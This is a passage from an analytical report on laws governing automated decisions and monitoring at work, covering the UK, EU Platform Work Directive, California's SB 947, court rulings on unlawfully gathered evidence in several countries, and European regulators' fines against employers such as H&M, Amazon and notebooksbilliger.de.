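The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets an employer make significant decisions by software alone on most of the GDPR's legal grounds, including legitimate interest. The employer must tell the worker about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data.

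The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a test that the EU has left to guidance and case law. A decision with only a nominal human reviewer should therefore count as solely automated in Britain too. But a British employer can now let software decide first and offer a human review afterwards. An employee with long enough service can still claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal would consider whether the employer had investigated properly.

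The EU has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Commission has proposed amending it. This omnibus proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus that has already become law and postponed parts of the AI Act. Currently, an employer that claims it had to automate a decision to perform a contract has a weaker case if a person could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

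Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position. That is plausible, although Article 22's safeguards would still have given the drivers a right to human intervention. The proposal could do more damage by giving companies broader grounds to refuse access requests, for example when a worker is gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Amsterdam drivers used access requests to obtain information that became important to their claims.

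The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the final wording is not yet settled.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps stronger protection than the GDPR does. About 43 million people in the EU do this work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Most of the directive's rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees.

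Article 7 stops platforms from using automated systems to process certain data at all. They may not:

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state;
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union;
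- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, health or union membership;
- identify someone by comparing biometric data with a database.

The first of these bans is not limited to biometric data, so it is broader than the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition as the Commission interprets it. It applies even if a platform infers riders' emotions from their words instead of their voices.

Unlike Article 22, the rules on decisions require a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, so the platform cannot justify automating it by arguing that this was necessary or that the worker consented. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and may not punish staff for doing so. The ban on punishment matters because a reviewer who risks a bad appraisal for rejecting too many alerts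 has little real authority.

Workers also have a right to an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, so they do not have to prove that the decision was fully automated. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Data protection authorities enforce these rules with fines up to the higher of the GDPR's two maximums.

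Few workers can use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia, and found that about half of the other 24 member states were debating bills. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had urged the government to present a bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

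The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The Commission can take the late governments to the EU Court, which can fine them. But if a platform closes a courier's account in the meantime, the courier has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### California's SB 947

California also has a law specifically about work, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 1883, the ban on inferring emotions. SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to private and public employers of any size.

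Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Such a system is software that produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. These rules do not apply when the employer treats the score as a minor factor.

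The new law does not define "solely" or "primarily" or give guidance on the line between them. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* found the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 unclear on the same point. An employer can probably avoid relying "solely" on a score by having someone check it, but it cannot be sure when the score becomes the primary reason for a decision.

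The corroboration requirement is also modest. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to review material such as evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. That is sensible advice, but the law lists these only as examples and lets the reviewer use the data that produced the score. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the software read the data correctly without asking whether the data proved any misconduct.

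An employer that relied primarily on the system to make a decision must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must state that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and name someone she can contact. She can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, but the law does not require the employer to explain how the system weighed it.

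The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. They can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Once they show that an employer used an automated decision system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. As in Amsterdam, the burden of proof falls on the side that has the records.

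*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) confirms that the law has no private right of action, so an employee does not get the same advantage in a lawsuit of her own. Since SB 947 is part of the Labor Code, employees may try to sue on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act, as they may with AB 1883. The $500 penalty alone would hardly deter a large company. An employer that dismissed 50 people without the notice would owe $25,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation.

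A union can agree to give up these protections, but the collective agreement must explicitly waive the law, set out wages and working conditions, and provide "protection from algorithmic management". The union could use this to obtain safeguards better suited to its members' work, such as a joint review panel. However, the law does not specify how much protection the agreement must provide, whereas a German works agreement cannot go below the GDPR's standard.

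### How SB 947 became narrower

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, mainly because he thought its notice requirements would affect harmless tools. The CHRO Association's *California Passes Law Restricting Use of AI* describes the bill as covering much more than discipline. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB7* also covered independent contractors.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
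|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Also hiring, evaluation and pay | Discipline and dismissal |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice | Before and after use | After use, if the employer relied primarily on the system |

The legislature weakened the new bill as well. The May 2026 version prohibited "predictive behavior analysis" for employment decisions, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026). The final law omits this ban, which could have ruled out discipline based on a leak-risk score.

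In June, the bill still required the human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). That would have made it hard for a reviewer to rely only on the data behind the score. Earlier versions also let workers request a copy of the last 12 months of data, but the legislature replaced this with the right to a description. With a copy, an employee could have checked for errors herself instead of depending on what the employer chooses to include in a description.

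SB 947 adds to California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect six months before it does. An employer that gives the notice required by SB 947 does not have to give a similar notice under most other state laws, but businesses subject to the privacy rules must still follow them.

### Colorado and Connecticut

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI decisions. It would have required employers to assess their systems regularly and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

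The new Colorado law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Employers must give notice when they use software that materially influences decisions such as hiring or dismissal, and explain an unfavourable decision afterwards. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for human review, but the employer has to provide the review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The attorney general enforces the law, and workers cannot sue under it.

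Connecticut also passed an AI law in 2026, which relies mainly on disclosure. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants and employees when they use automated technology in employment decisions. An employer also cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. Neither state requires an employer to prove that monitoring was necessary, so an employer that discloses its scoring can generally keep using it.

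### One flagged worker under three laws

In the message-scoring example, suppose the demoted employee's score reaches 85 after she copies the folder and complains about her manager. An analyst opens a case, and a manager dismisses her the same afternoon without asking her to explain.

| | Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | People whose data the GDPR covers | People working through platforms | Employees in California |
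| When it applies | Software alone makes a significant decision | Software makes or supports a decision | The employer relies primarily on software |
| What the employer must do | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies | Have a person decide, give reasons and review on request | Have a person corroborate the output, then give notice |
| Maximum fine or penalty | €20 million or 4% of turnover | The same | $500 per violation |

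Under Article 22, she would argue that the manager merely approved the score. The Amsterdam ruling would help her, because the firm did not hear her side and may be unable to show what the manager considered. If managers dismiss almost everyone who scores above 80, *SCHUFA* would also support her argument. The firm would answer that the manager saw the log of the copied folder and considered it a serious breach. If that is true, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, even if it was hasty.

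An employee may have a stronger case if the software acts before a manager does. Some products automatically block flagged employees from certain activities. If a block kept an employee from working for a week and cost her a bonus, no manager would have made that decision, and she could argue that it affected her significantly.

The EU Platform Work Directive would not help an office employee, because it covers only platform work. A courier working through a platform could object much earlier, because the platform could not lawfully scan his private messages or look for "emotional outbursts" in them. If it suspended his account over a copied folder, he would receive written reasons and could demand a review, whether or not a manager had genuinely made the decision.

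In California, the firm would have to determine whether the score was its primary reason for dismissing her. It could say that it dismissed her for copying the folder and that the score only drew its attention to the copying. If the records support this, SB 947 requires neither corroboration nor notice. An employer therefore has a reason to cite only the event in its written decision and leave out the score, even if no one would have investigated the employee without the score.

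If the firm did rely on the score, corroboration could become circular. The law accepts personnel files as support, and hers records the demotion that made the software start scoring her. The file would seem to confirm the alert when it only repeats one of its causes. A careful reviewer would notice this and ask what was in the folder and whether she had permission to copy it, but the law does not clearly require those questions.

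### Whether a nominal reviewer defeats the rules

Critics of human-review duties argue that employers can satisfy them by having someone approve automated decisions without examining them. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation, especially when they have many cases and little time, and a reviewer who overrules an alert may be blamed if the worker later leaks something. The Uber case supports this criticism because the company could not show that its review was meaningful, even though it had a review team and required two people to agree.

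But Uber lost on that point after the court looked at what the reviewers knew, what they could change and whether they had heard the drivers. An employer can get around the rule with a nominal reviewer only if nobody examines the review or the worker has to prove what happened inside the company. SB 947 puts the burden of proof on the employer, but only public authorities can bring a case under it, except possibly for suits on the state's behalf. A worker can sue under the GDPR but may need to make an access request to find out that software was involved.

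A regulator can also test the review by checking how often reviewers reject the software's alerts. In the hypothetical firm of 10,000 employees, the software flagged about 109 people, about 100 of whom would leak nothing, so reviewers who examined the alerts properly should reject most of them. If they confirmed 105 as grounds for action, either the software was far more accurate than assumed or they barely examined the alerts. The rejection rate proves little without an independent estimate of the software's accuracy, because good reviewers should rarely overrule a very accurate system. Of the three laws, only the Platform Work Directive requires the company to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

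Even a conscientious reviewer may see only what the software shows her. If the case file contains an angry message, a demotion and a copied folder, she may find the alert convincing, but the file might not include the email in which another manager asked the employee to take the files home. She can learn about that email by talking to the employee, so a duty to hear the worker before deciding would probably prevent more mistakes than a general duty of human oversight. Ordinary employment law in many European countries already requires a hearing or a proper investigation before dismissal, but most American employees have no such right.

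Review also comes too late to prevent some harm. It can stop an unjustified dismissal, but by then the software has scanned everyone's messages, and an innocent employee may have spent a month under investigation.

### Plans for an EU law covering all workers

On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. Parliament wanted people rather than software to make decisions such as those on dismissal and pay, and wanted to ban practices such as monitoring workers' emotions and private communications. Such a law would in effect extend much of the Platform Work Directive to offices and factories. The resolution does not bind employers, and the Commission can decline the request if it gives reasons.

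The Commission plans to respond with the algorithmic management chapter of its Quality Jobs Act. Trade unions want the Act to guarantee that people keep the power to decide on employment matters, according to *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), an article by Finunions, the Finnish unions' Brussels office. Aloisi and De Stefano also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy from vendors and to be required to suspend harmful systems. That requirement would address a weakness of individual review, which may correct one worker's score while the same system keeps scoring everyone else.

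The Commission had not proposed the Quality Jobs Act by 7 December 2026, when Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the text was due on 15 December and that unions were already asking for changes. Any new duties could be years away, since the Platform Work Directive took almost three years to go from proposal to adoption, and governments then had another two years to apply it.

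## Whether unlawfully gathered data can be used to dismiss someone

Until the EU adopts new duties, a European worker dismissed over monitoring data usually has to challenge the dismissal in a labour court. If the employer gathered the data unlawfully, the judge has to decide whether to consider it anyway.

Whether judges accept unlawfully gathered data affects how well the rules on monitoring deter employers. An employer may be unable to justify a dismissal without the data, but if the judge accepts them, the dismissal can stand and the employer risks only a fine or damages. Damages can be as low as €200, the amount a German employee won over the Workday transfers. German and French courts now accept such evidence in many cases, and the CJEU held in June 2026 that the GDPR does not prevent this.

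### The German test

German judges exclude evidence in civil cases on constitutional grounds. Courts must respect basic rights, and a judge who examines a recording may continue or deepen the employer's intrusion into the worker's private life. The Federal Labour Court excludes evidence only where using it would violate the worker's basic rights in this way, so a breach of data protection law by the employer is not enough on its own.

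In Germany, a court can exclude the employer's allegations as well as its recordings. Parties to a civil case must tell the truth, so a worker would otherwise have to confirm any correct allegation based on the unlawful monitoring.

The 2017 keylogger case met the test. The firm had recorded everything the web developer typed, without suspecting him of wrongdoing or properly telling him. According to Schreiner, the Federal Labour Court hinted that even his consent would not have made this lawful. Without the keylogger data, the firm could not prove its reasons for dismissing him, so he got his job back.

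### A missing shift at a foundry

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) reached a different result in *2 AZR 296/22* on 29 June 2023. A team leader at a foundry had signed up for a paid overtime shift on a Saturday in June 2018. He entered through a gate with a clearly visible camera. After an anonymous tip, the employer checked the footage, which it said showed him leaving before the shift began. The employer dismissed him in October 2019.

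He said he had worked the shift. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary, *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22*, adds that he relied on signs at the gate stating that the company kept recordings for only 96 hours. The law firm Loschelder's *Täterschutz durch Datenschutz* (2022) reports that the Higher Labour Court of Lower Saxony refused to consider either the video or the electronic entry records and found the dismissal invalid.

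The Federal Labour Court overturned that judgment. It held that even if the monitoring had breached data protection law, courts must normally consider footage from an open camera when an employer offers it to prove intentional misconduct. The worker knew about the camera and, if the employer's account was true, chose to cheat in front of it. The judges summed this up as "Datenschutz ist kein Tatenschutz", meaning that data protection does not protect wrongdoing.

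They left room for exceptions where open monitoring is itself a serious violation, such as cameras in toilets or changing rooms, or constant surveillance that workers cannot escape. They doubted that the GDPR requires even these exceptions. They thought that, at most, it could require courts to exclude the data where the violation was serious and other sanctions, such as fines and damages, would be wholly inadequate.

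The court sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether the dismissal was valid. The ruling is also narrower than its slogan suggests, because it concerns open monitoring and intentional misconduct. It therefore gives weaker support to an employer that uses unlawfully gathered productivity data to dismiss someone for working slowly.

A 2007 works agreement at the plant reportedly barred the employer from evaluating individual employees' entry records. The court held that labour courts could use the records even if the employer had broken this agreement, because an employer and a works council cannot change court procedure. Otherwise admissible evidence can also be used if the employer did not get the works council's agreement to the cameras.

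After this ruling, a worker accused of intentional misconduct cannot keep data out of court by citing a works agreement in which the employer promised not to use the data for discipline. The works council can still seek an injunction, but only if it discovers the monitoring.

### The CJEU and the eBay account

The CJEU considered the same problem on 18 June 2026, in a case summarised in ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026). NTH Haustechnik, a heating and air-conditioning company, had ended a woman's contract, but she still had access to its premises and computers. Three years later, the company logged into her private eBay account with her username and password and discovered that she had sold goods it claimed to own.

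The Higher Labour Court of Lower Saxony asked the CJEU whether it could use this evidence and, in a question published on EUR-Lex, whether the company needed an interest beyond proving its case. The CJEU did not require one. It held that neither the GDPR nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights stops a national court from using evidence that a party obtained in breach of data protection law. National law determines what evidence is admissible, and a court that applies it is fulfilling a legal duty, which gives the court its own ground for processing the data.

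MLex's *Illegally stored personal data can be used as evidence in trial* (2025) reports that Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the CJEU, wanted national courts to ensure that using such data was proportionate. The CJEU was less cautious, holding that a court need not assess proportionality separately each time it processes data, provided that it uses only what is necessary. Before disclosing the data to the parties or anyone else, a national court must also check whether it can limit what they see.

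As datenrecht.ch points out, the judgment corrects the Federal Labour Court's view that the GDPR's exception to the right to erasure for legal claims is a legal ground for using data. The correction changes little, because the German judges had also relied on Article 6 and national procedural law.

Chambers' *GDPR and Evidence Obtained by Employers* describes the judgment as a middle position in which the original breach still matters, but it matters only to the extent that national law provides. Countries may keep strict rules on evidence, but a worker in a country with lenient rules cannot use the GDPR to demand stricter ones.

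### Indispensable evidence in France

French courts used to treat two kinds of evidence differently. NMCG's *One everywhere, proof in the middle* defines illicit evidence as evidence obtained in direct violation of a law or fundamental right, and unfair evidence as evidence gathered without a person's knowledge or through a trick. In November 2020 (no. 17-19.523), the labour chamber of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, held that judges could admit illicit evidence after weighing the rights involved. The evidence in that case was log data that the news agency AFP had used to identify an employee. Unfair evidence remained automatically inadmissible, a rule the full court had confirmed in 2011, according to the trade union confederation CFDT (2025).

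The full Cour de cassation abandoned its rule against admitting unfairly obtained evidence in French civil cases on 22 December 2023. A company had dismissed a salesman for gross misconduct and relied on secret recordings of its conversations with him, which the appeal court in Orléans had refused to consider. *n° 20-20.648* (2023) requires judges to weigh the right to prove one's case against conflicting rights such as privacy. They can admit unfair evidence if it is indispensable to proving the case and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to the aim.

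Later rulings show that courts enforce the "indispensable" condition. The labour chamber first applied the test on 17 January 2024, against an employee who had secretly recorded a meeting with members of the staff health and safety committee to prove harassment. The court rejected the recording as disproportionate, LégiSocial reports.

A month later, the court ruled for a pharmacy that, after noticing missing stock, had checked footage from cameras about which it had not properly informed staff (no. 22-23.073). The court accepted the footage because only the manager had watched it, for a limited period, after other checks had failed. An employer that searches everyone's data first and looks for a reason afterwards could not make the same argument.

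However, the test makes unlawful evidence easier to justify when an employer has no other evidence, because an employer with good lawful evidence cannot show that it needs more. French judges can limit this problem by asking whether the employer tried lawful methods first, as they did in the pharmacy case.

Even if a court admits the evidence, the conduct it reveals may not be a ground for dismissal. In another case decided on 22 December 2023 (no. 21-11.330), an employer had dismissed a man over a private Facebook conversation that a colleague found on his work computer. The full court held that the conversation did not breach his employment contract, so it did not need to decide whether the employer could use it as evidence.

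### Stricter rules in Spain and Italy

Spanish law gives no effect to evidence obtained "directly or indirectly" by violating fundamental rights. Because the rule covers indirect evidence, if an employer uses an unlawful search to learn where to look and then presents only what it finds there, courts can exclude those later findings too.

The effect on the dismissal is less certain. If a Spanish court declares a dismissal void, the employer must take the worker back and pay the lost wages. If the court declares it merely unfair, the employer can usually choose to pay compensation instead, at 33 days' pay per year of service up to a limit. In a 2021 case about an employer that had monitored an employee's computer, the Constitutional Court held that the constitution does not require courts to declare a dismissal void just because the evidence for it was gathered in violation of fundamental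 rights (ruling 61/2021). An employer may therefore be unable to use its evidence but still be able to end the employment by paying compensation.

In Italy, the main basis for excluding unlawfully gathered monitoring data is Article 4 of the Workers' Statute. An employer that breaks the article's rules on notice and data protection may not use the data against a worker. The position is less clear outside Article 4, because Italy's privacy code leaves the use of unlawfully processed data in court to the rules of procedure.

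Austria gives works councils a strong veto over monitoring but has weak rules against using unlawfully obtained evidence. In Schreiner's case report, the Austrian lawyer Birgit Vogt-Majarek concludes that the German keylogger would have been unlawful in Austria without the works council's consent, but that a court could probably still have used the data it recorded. Werderitsch (2026), in *Beweisverwertungsverbote im Lichte der DSGVO*, calls the prevailing Austrian approach the "principle of separation", meaning that a breach in obtaining evidence does not by itself decide whether a court may use it. An Austrian works council therefore protects workers best by stopping the monitoring before it produces evidence.

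### The United States

Excluding evidence would help few American workers, since most private-sector employees work at will and can be dismissed without proof of misconduct. The constitutional rule that keeps unlawfully seized evidence out of criminal trials restrains the government, not private employers. The Wiretap Act bars courts from receiving unlawfully intercepted phone calls and spoken conversations as evidence, but not emails and chats.

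Monitoring data matter more when a worker claims discrimination. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a woman claimed that a newspaper had dismissed her because of her age, then admitted during the lawsuit that she had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court let her claim continue. But it held that if the employer would have dismissed her for the copying alone, she should generally not get her job back and should receive lost pay only up to the date the employer found out. An employer facing such a lawsuit therefore has a financial reason to search its logs for past misconduct.

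The brewer Anheuser-Busch broke the law by installing hidden cameras without bargaining with the union, then used the footage to discipline employees. In 2007 the US National Labor Relations Board refused to order reinstatement or back pay for them, because federal law does not allow either for employees disciplined for cause.

### Truth and incentives

Judges have serious reasons to admit unlawfully gathered evidence. A court that ignores a clear recording of theft may have to order the employer to keep paying the worker who stole from it. The right to a fair trial includes a chance to prove one's case, and workers need that chance too, for instance to prove harassment with a secret recording. Excluding evidence also helps workers who did something wrong the most, and does not directly help innocent colleagues whom the employer monitored just as closely. Fines and damages can punish the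 employer without distorting the court's view of the facts.

This argument depends on employers actually having to pay, but a regulator may never hear about the monitoring, and small damages give workers little reason to sue. A dismissed worker has a strong reason to expose unlawful monitoring if doing so could save her job. Excluding the evidence also takes away part of what the employer hoped to gain, whereas it can budget for small damages.

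Figures from two German cases suggest the financial stakes an employer might weigh. In the foundry case, the company asked the court, as a fallback, to end the contract for a severance payment of no more than €50,000. In May 2025, the Higher Labour Court in Hamm awarded an unusually high €15,000 to a worker whose employer had filmed him almost constantly for 22 months (18 SLa 959/24). If admissible footage saved an employer the full €50,000, the employer could pay one such award and still be €35,000 better off. The risk of a €1 million fine would outweigh that gain only if the employer thought the chance of being fined was above 3.5%.

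If other workers sue as well, the employer may end up worse off, since four awards of €15,000 would cost more than it had saved. Monitoring the whole staff is therefore riskier than monitoring one suspect, if the others find out. The law firm Heuking's *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026) warns that employers can also be ordered to erase data and can suffer damage to their reputation. Workers may also leave. Härting reports that in February 2024 a labour court in Nordhausen held that a hairdresser could quit without notice because her employer had filmed the till area without cause. However, a worker who uses this remedy gives up her job, which may suit an employer that wanted her gone.

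Even a strict rule excluding unlawfully gathered data from court would deter only some monitoring. It would have no effect on an employer that uses scores to allocate bonuses or put pressure on staff and never goes to court. An employer can also confront a worker with what it knows and obtain a confession or a resignation, so no judge examines the monitoring.

In the message-scoring example, a German court would probably treat the angry message and the copied folder differently. If the firm had secretly scanned every message without suspecting anyone of misconduct, the scanner would resemble the keylogger, and the court might well exclude the message. But if staff knew that the firm logged file transfers, the court would probably accept the log, even if the works council had never agreed to it. The firm could then prove the copying without the score, but it would still have to show that the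 copying was serious enough to justify dismissal.

A French court would have little reason to admit the message if the log already proved the copying, and a private complaint about a manager would be a weak ground for dismissal. In Spain, the employee could argue that the court should exclude the log too, since the firm checked it only because unlawful scanning had flagged her. An employer in an American at-will state could dismiss her without proving that she copied anything.

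## What regulators have done: complaints, fines and appeals in Europe

If a labour court accepts unlawfully gathered data as evidence, the employer's main remaining risk is a fine or a claim for damages. European regulators have imposed some large fines over monitoring, but they decide few workplace cases and rarely examine software that scores or ranks employees.

### A study of ten countries

Gaudio and Nogarede's study, published in December 2025, is the broadest survey of this record. National experts answered a questionnaire about complaints, regulators' decisions and court cases in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. They covered regulators' activity up to the end of 2024 and court cases up to 30 September 2025, or February 2025 for the Netherlands. The study's coverage therefore ends before the ruling that reduced Amazon's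 French fine.

A foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats commissioned the study with an Austrian chamber of labour, which represents employees. Both have an interest in stronger workers' rights, and the study recommends new powers for unions. But if its central finding, that there are few cases, were wrong, employers or regulators could easily refute it by pointing to cases it missed.

Most of the decisions the experts found concern cameras, work email, GPS tracking of company vehicles, or employers that ignored workers' requests for their data. Outside platform work, they found few decisions on algorithmic management or on Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, with the Amazon warehouse cases the main exception. Yet algorithmic management influences the work of 42% of EU workers, according to a 2024 Eurofound survey cited in the study.

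Regulators also differ widely in how active they are. Italy's regulator has opened several prominent investigations on its own initiative, including those into delivery platforms. Regulators in Belgium, Germany and Spain have become busier, although their numbers remain modest. The experts describe enforcement in Austria, Ireland and the Netherlands as restrained or weak. Bavaria had fewer than five complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 employees would face less than one complaint every two years.

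No authority in the study publishes detailed statistics on workplace cases. Regulators define workplace data differently, and most do not publish all their decisions. They could report in more detail, since the Dutch consumer authority already breaks down its complaints, investigations and fines by sector. The experts noticed that regulators receive many more complaints than they formally decide, but could not tell whether the rest were settled, withdrawn or forgotten.

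### Why there are so few cases

One cause is a lack of staff and funds at the regulators, which the German and Austrian experts both report. Austria's authority has responded by closing cases quickly, for example by giving complainants short deadlines to object or by dropping a case once the employer belatedly complies. An employer that expects this treatment can install a legally doubtful system and correct it only if someone complains.

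Most regulators also wait for individual complaints. Before complaining, a worker has to know about the monitoring, suspect it is unlawful, and risk annoying her employer. She will usually notice a camera above her desk, but she may never learn that software has scored her messages. This may partly explain why cameras dominate the case record.

Labour law explains some of the gap. Judges and lawyers in labour courts tend to rely on national employment rules they know well and cite the GDPR only in support. A worker may therefore win a dispute about monitoring without it counting as a GDPR case, so weak GDPR enforcement does not always leave workers without a remedy.

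### Complaints by unions under Article 80

Article 80 of the GDPR could reduce the burden on individual workers. Article 80(1) lets a worker ask a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, if the organisation pursues the public interest and is active in data protection. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to complain without anyone's instructions, so no employee would have to be named as the complainant.

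Among the ten countries, only France has expressly adopted the second option for workers' data. The Netherlands and Poland reach a similar result through other rules, in Poland's case after long litigation. French law counts unions and works councils as such organisations, Italian law excludes them, and most of the other countries' laws are vague or do not address the question. The Belgian regulator refused to let an organisation combine several individual complaints into one.

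Gaudio and Nogarede want the EU to make the second paragraph of Article 80 compulsory and to recognise workers' representatives explicitly. These changes would help where employees are afraid to complain, but the French example suggests they would not be enough. French unions already have both advantages, yet the study found virtually no use of the article in employment disputes in any of the ten countries.

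Unions may have better options. In Italy and Spain, labour law gives them their own right to information about algorithms, and they have used it. The Spanish union CGT sued a company in its own name, and in July 2025 Spain's National Court held that the company had violated trade union freedom by failing to inform workers' representatives about the algorithms it used to manage staff.

### The main fines

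The table lists the best-known European fines for monitoring workers, along with two smaller French ones. A dash means no appeal ruling is known.

| Employer | Date of fine | Conduct | Original fine | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M, Germany | October 2020 | Notes on employees' private lives | €35.3 million | – |
| notebooksbilliger.de, Germany | December 2020 | 81 cameras covering work and break areas | €10.4 million | €700,000 in 2024, then €900,000 in 2025 |
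| Foodinho, Italy | June 2021 | Automated ranking of riders | €2.6 million | Annulled, then sent back to the lower court in 2023 |
| Deliveroo, Italy | July 2021 | Automated allocation of work and location tracking | €2.5 million | – |
| Amazon, France | December 2023 | Scanner indicators and 31-day storage | €32 million | €15 million in 2025 |
| Foodinho, Italy | November 2024 | Automated decisions and facial recognition | €5 million | – |
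| A property company, France | December 2024 | Software that timed inactivity and took screenshots; constant filming | €40,000 | – |
| A department store, France | September 2025 | Hidden cameras and microphones in stock areas | €100,000 | – |

The largest fine, 35.3 million euros against H&M, did not involve automated monitoring. EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020) describes how managers at the clothing company's service centre in Nuremberg had kept extensive records of some employees' private lives since at least 2014. The records came to light in October 2019, when a security breach made them available to the whole company for several hours, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* (2020). H&M reported the breach itself, and the regulator might not otherwise have learned of the practice.

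Chance or publicity played a part in other cases too. The CNIL investigated Amazon after press reports, and the Italian regulator opened its second Foodinho investigation after a rider died. These cases show that a regulator can act effectively once it knows about a system, but an employer whose software attracts no attention has much less reason to expect an investigation.

The regulator fined H&M about a year after the breach, but cases that went through the courts took far longer. Amazon's took six years and one month from the CNIL's inspection to the final ruling, and the notebooksbilliger.de case took eight years and nine months from the first complaint.

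Fines per worker vary widely. H&M had monitored several hundred employees, so its fine was about €70,500 each if there were 500 of them. The CNIL considered that Amazon's system affected several thousand people, and if there were 5,000, the reduced fine was €3,000 each. Foodinho's second fine covered more than 35,000 riders, or less than €143 each. The differences are partly deliberate, because the GDPR ties the maximum fine to a company's turnover and not to the number of people affected. An employer that monitors more people does not necessarily pay a larger fine.

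Workers usually receive none of the money from these fines. French fines go to the state budget, and the notebooksbilliger.de fine goes to the state treasury. According to DW's *H&M fined €35 million for privacy breaches*, H&M did promise compensation to people who had worked at the centre for at least a month since May 2018, but did not disclose the amount.

### How €10.4 million became €900,000

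In December 2020, Lower Saxony's regulator fined the electronics retailer notebooksbilliger.de for filming employees without a legal ground and storing some of the recordings for 60 days. The company argued that it needed the cameras to investigate theft and track goods. Courts convicted four former employees of serious gang theft involving 96 laptops and 18 smartphones, according to heise online's *notebooksbilliger.de sues to reduce GDPR fine*.

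The Regional Court in Hanover agreed in May 2024 that the monitoring was unlawful. Clyde & Co's *Record Reduction* (2026) reports that the judges found the cameras had not prevented theft effectively, because the thieves avoided them. They also held that deterrence alone cannot justify filming employees permanently, since that argument would allow surveillance to expand without limit. The company could have stored recordings for longer than the usual 72 hours if it had written a proper plan beforehand.

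The court nevertheless cut the fine by 93%. The legal maximum was €29.4 million, or 4% of the company's annual turnover of €735.8 million. The regulator had used a German method based mainly on turnover and set the fine at about a third of the maximum. The judges instead followed the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, which give more weight to the offence. They classed the breach as minor, which reduced the upper limit to a tenth of the legal maximum, about €2.9 million. They then took off a quarter because the company's profit margin was only 1.8%, leaving about €2.2 million. After allowing for mitigating circumstances, they set the fine at €700,000.

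Public prosecutors appealed and asked for a fine of at least €5 million. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Celle raised the fine by only €200,000. It held that the Hanover judges had been wrong to be lenient on the grounds that the GDPR was new, and that damage to the company's reputation could not be decisive. The final fine was still less than a tenth of the original.

At a margin of 1.8%, the company earned about €13 million a year. The original fine was almost 80% of that, and the reduced fine was about 7%, or less than four weeks' profit. The lower amount is easier to defend as punishment for a company that cooperated and removed or realigned its cameras, but it is a weak deterrent to companies that expect to save money by monitoring.

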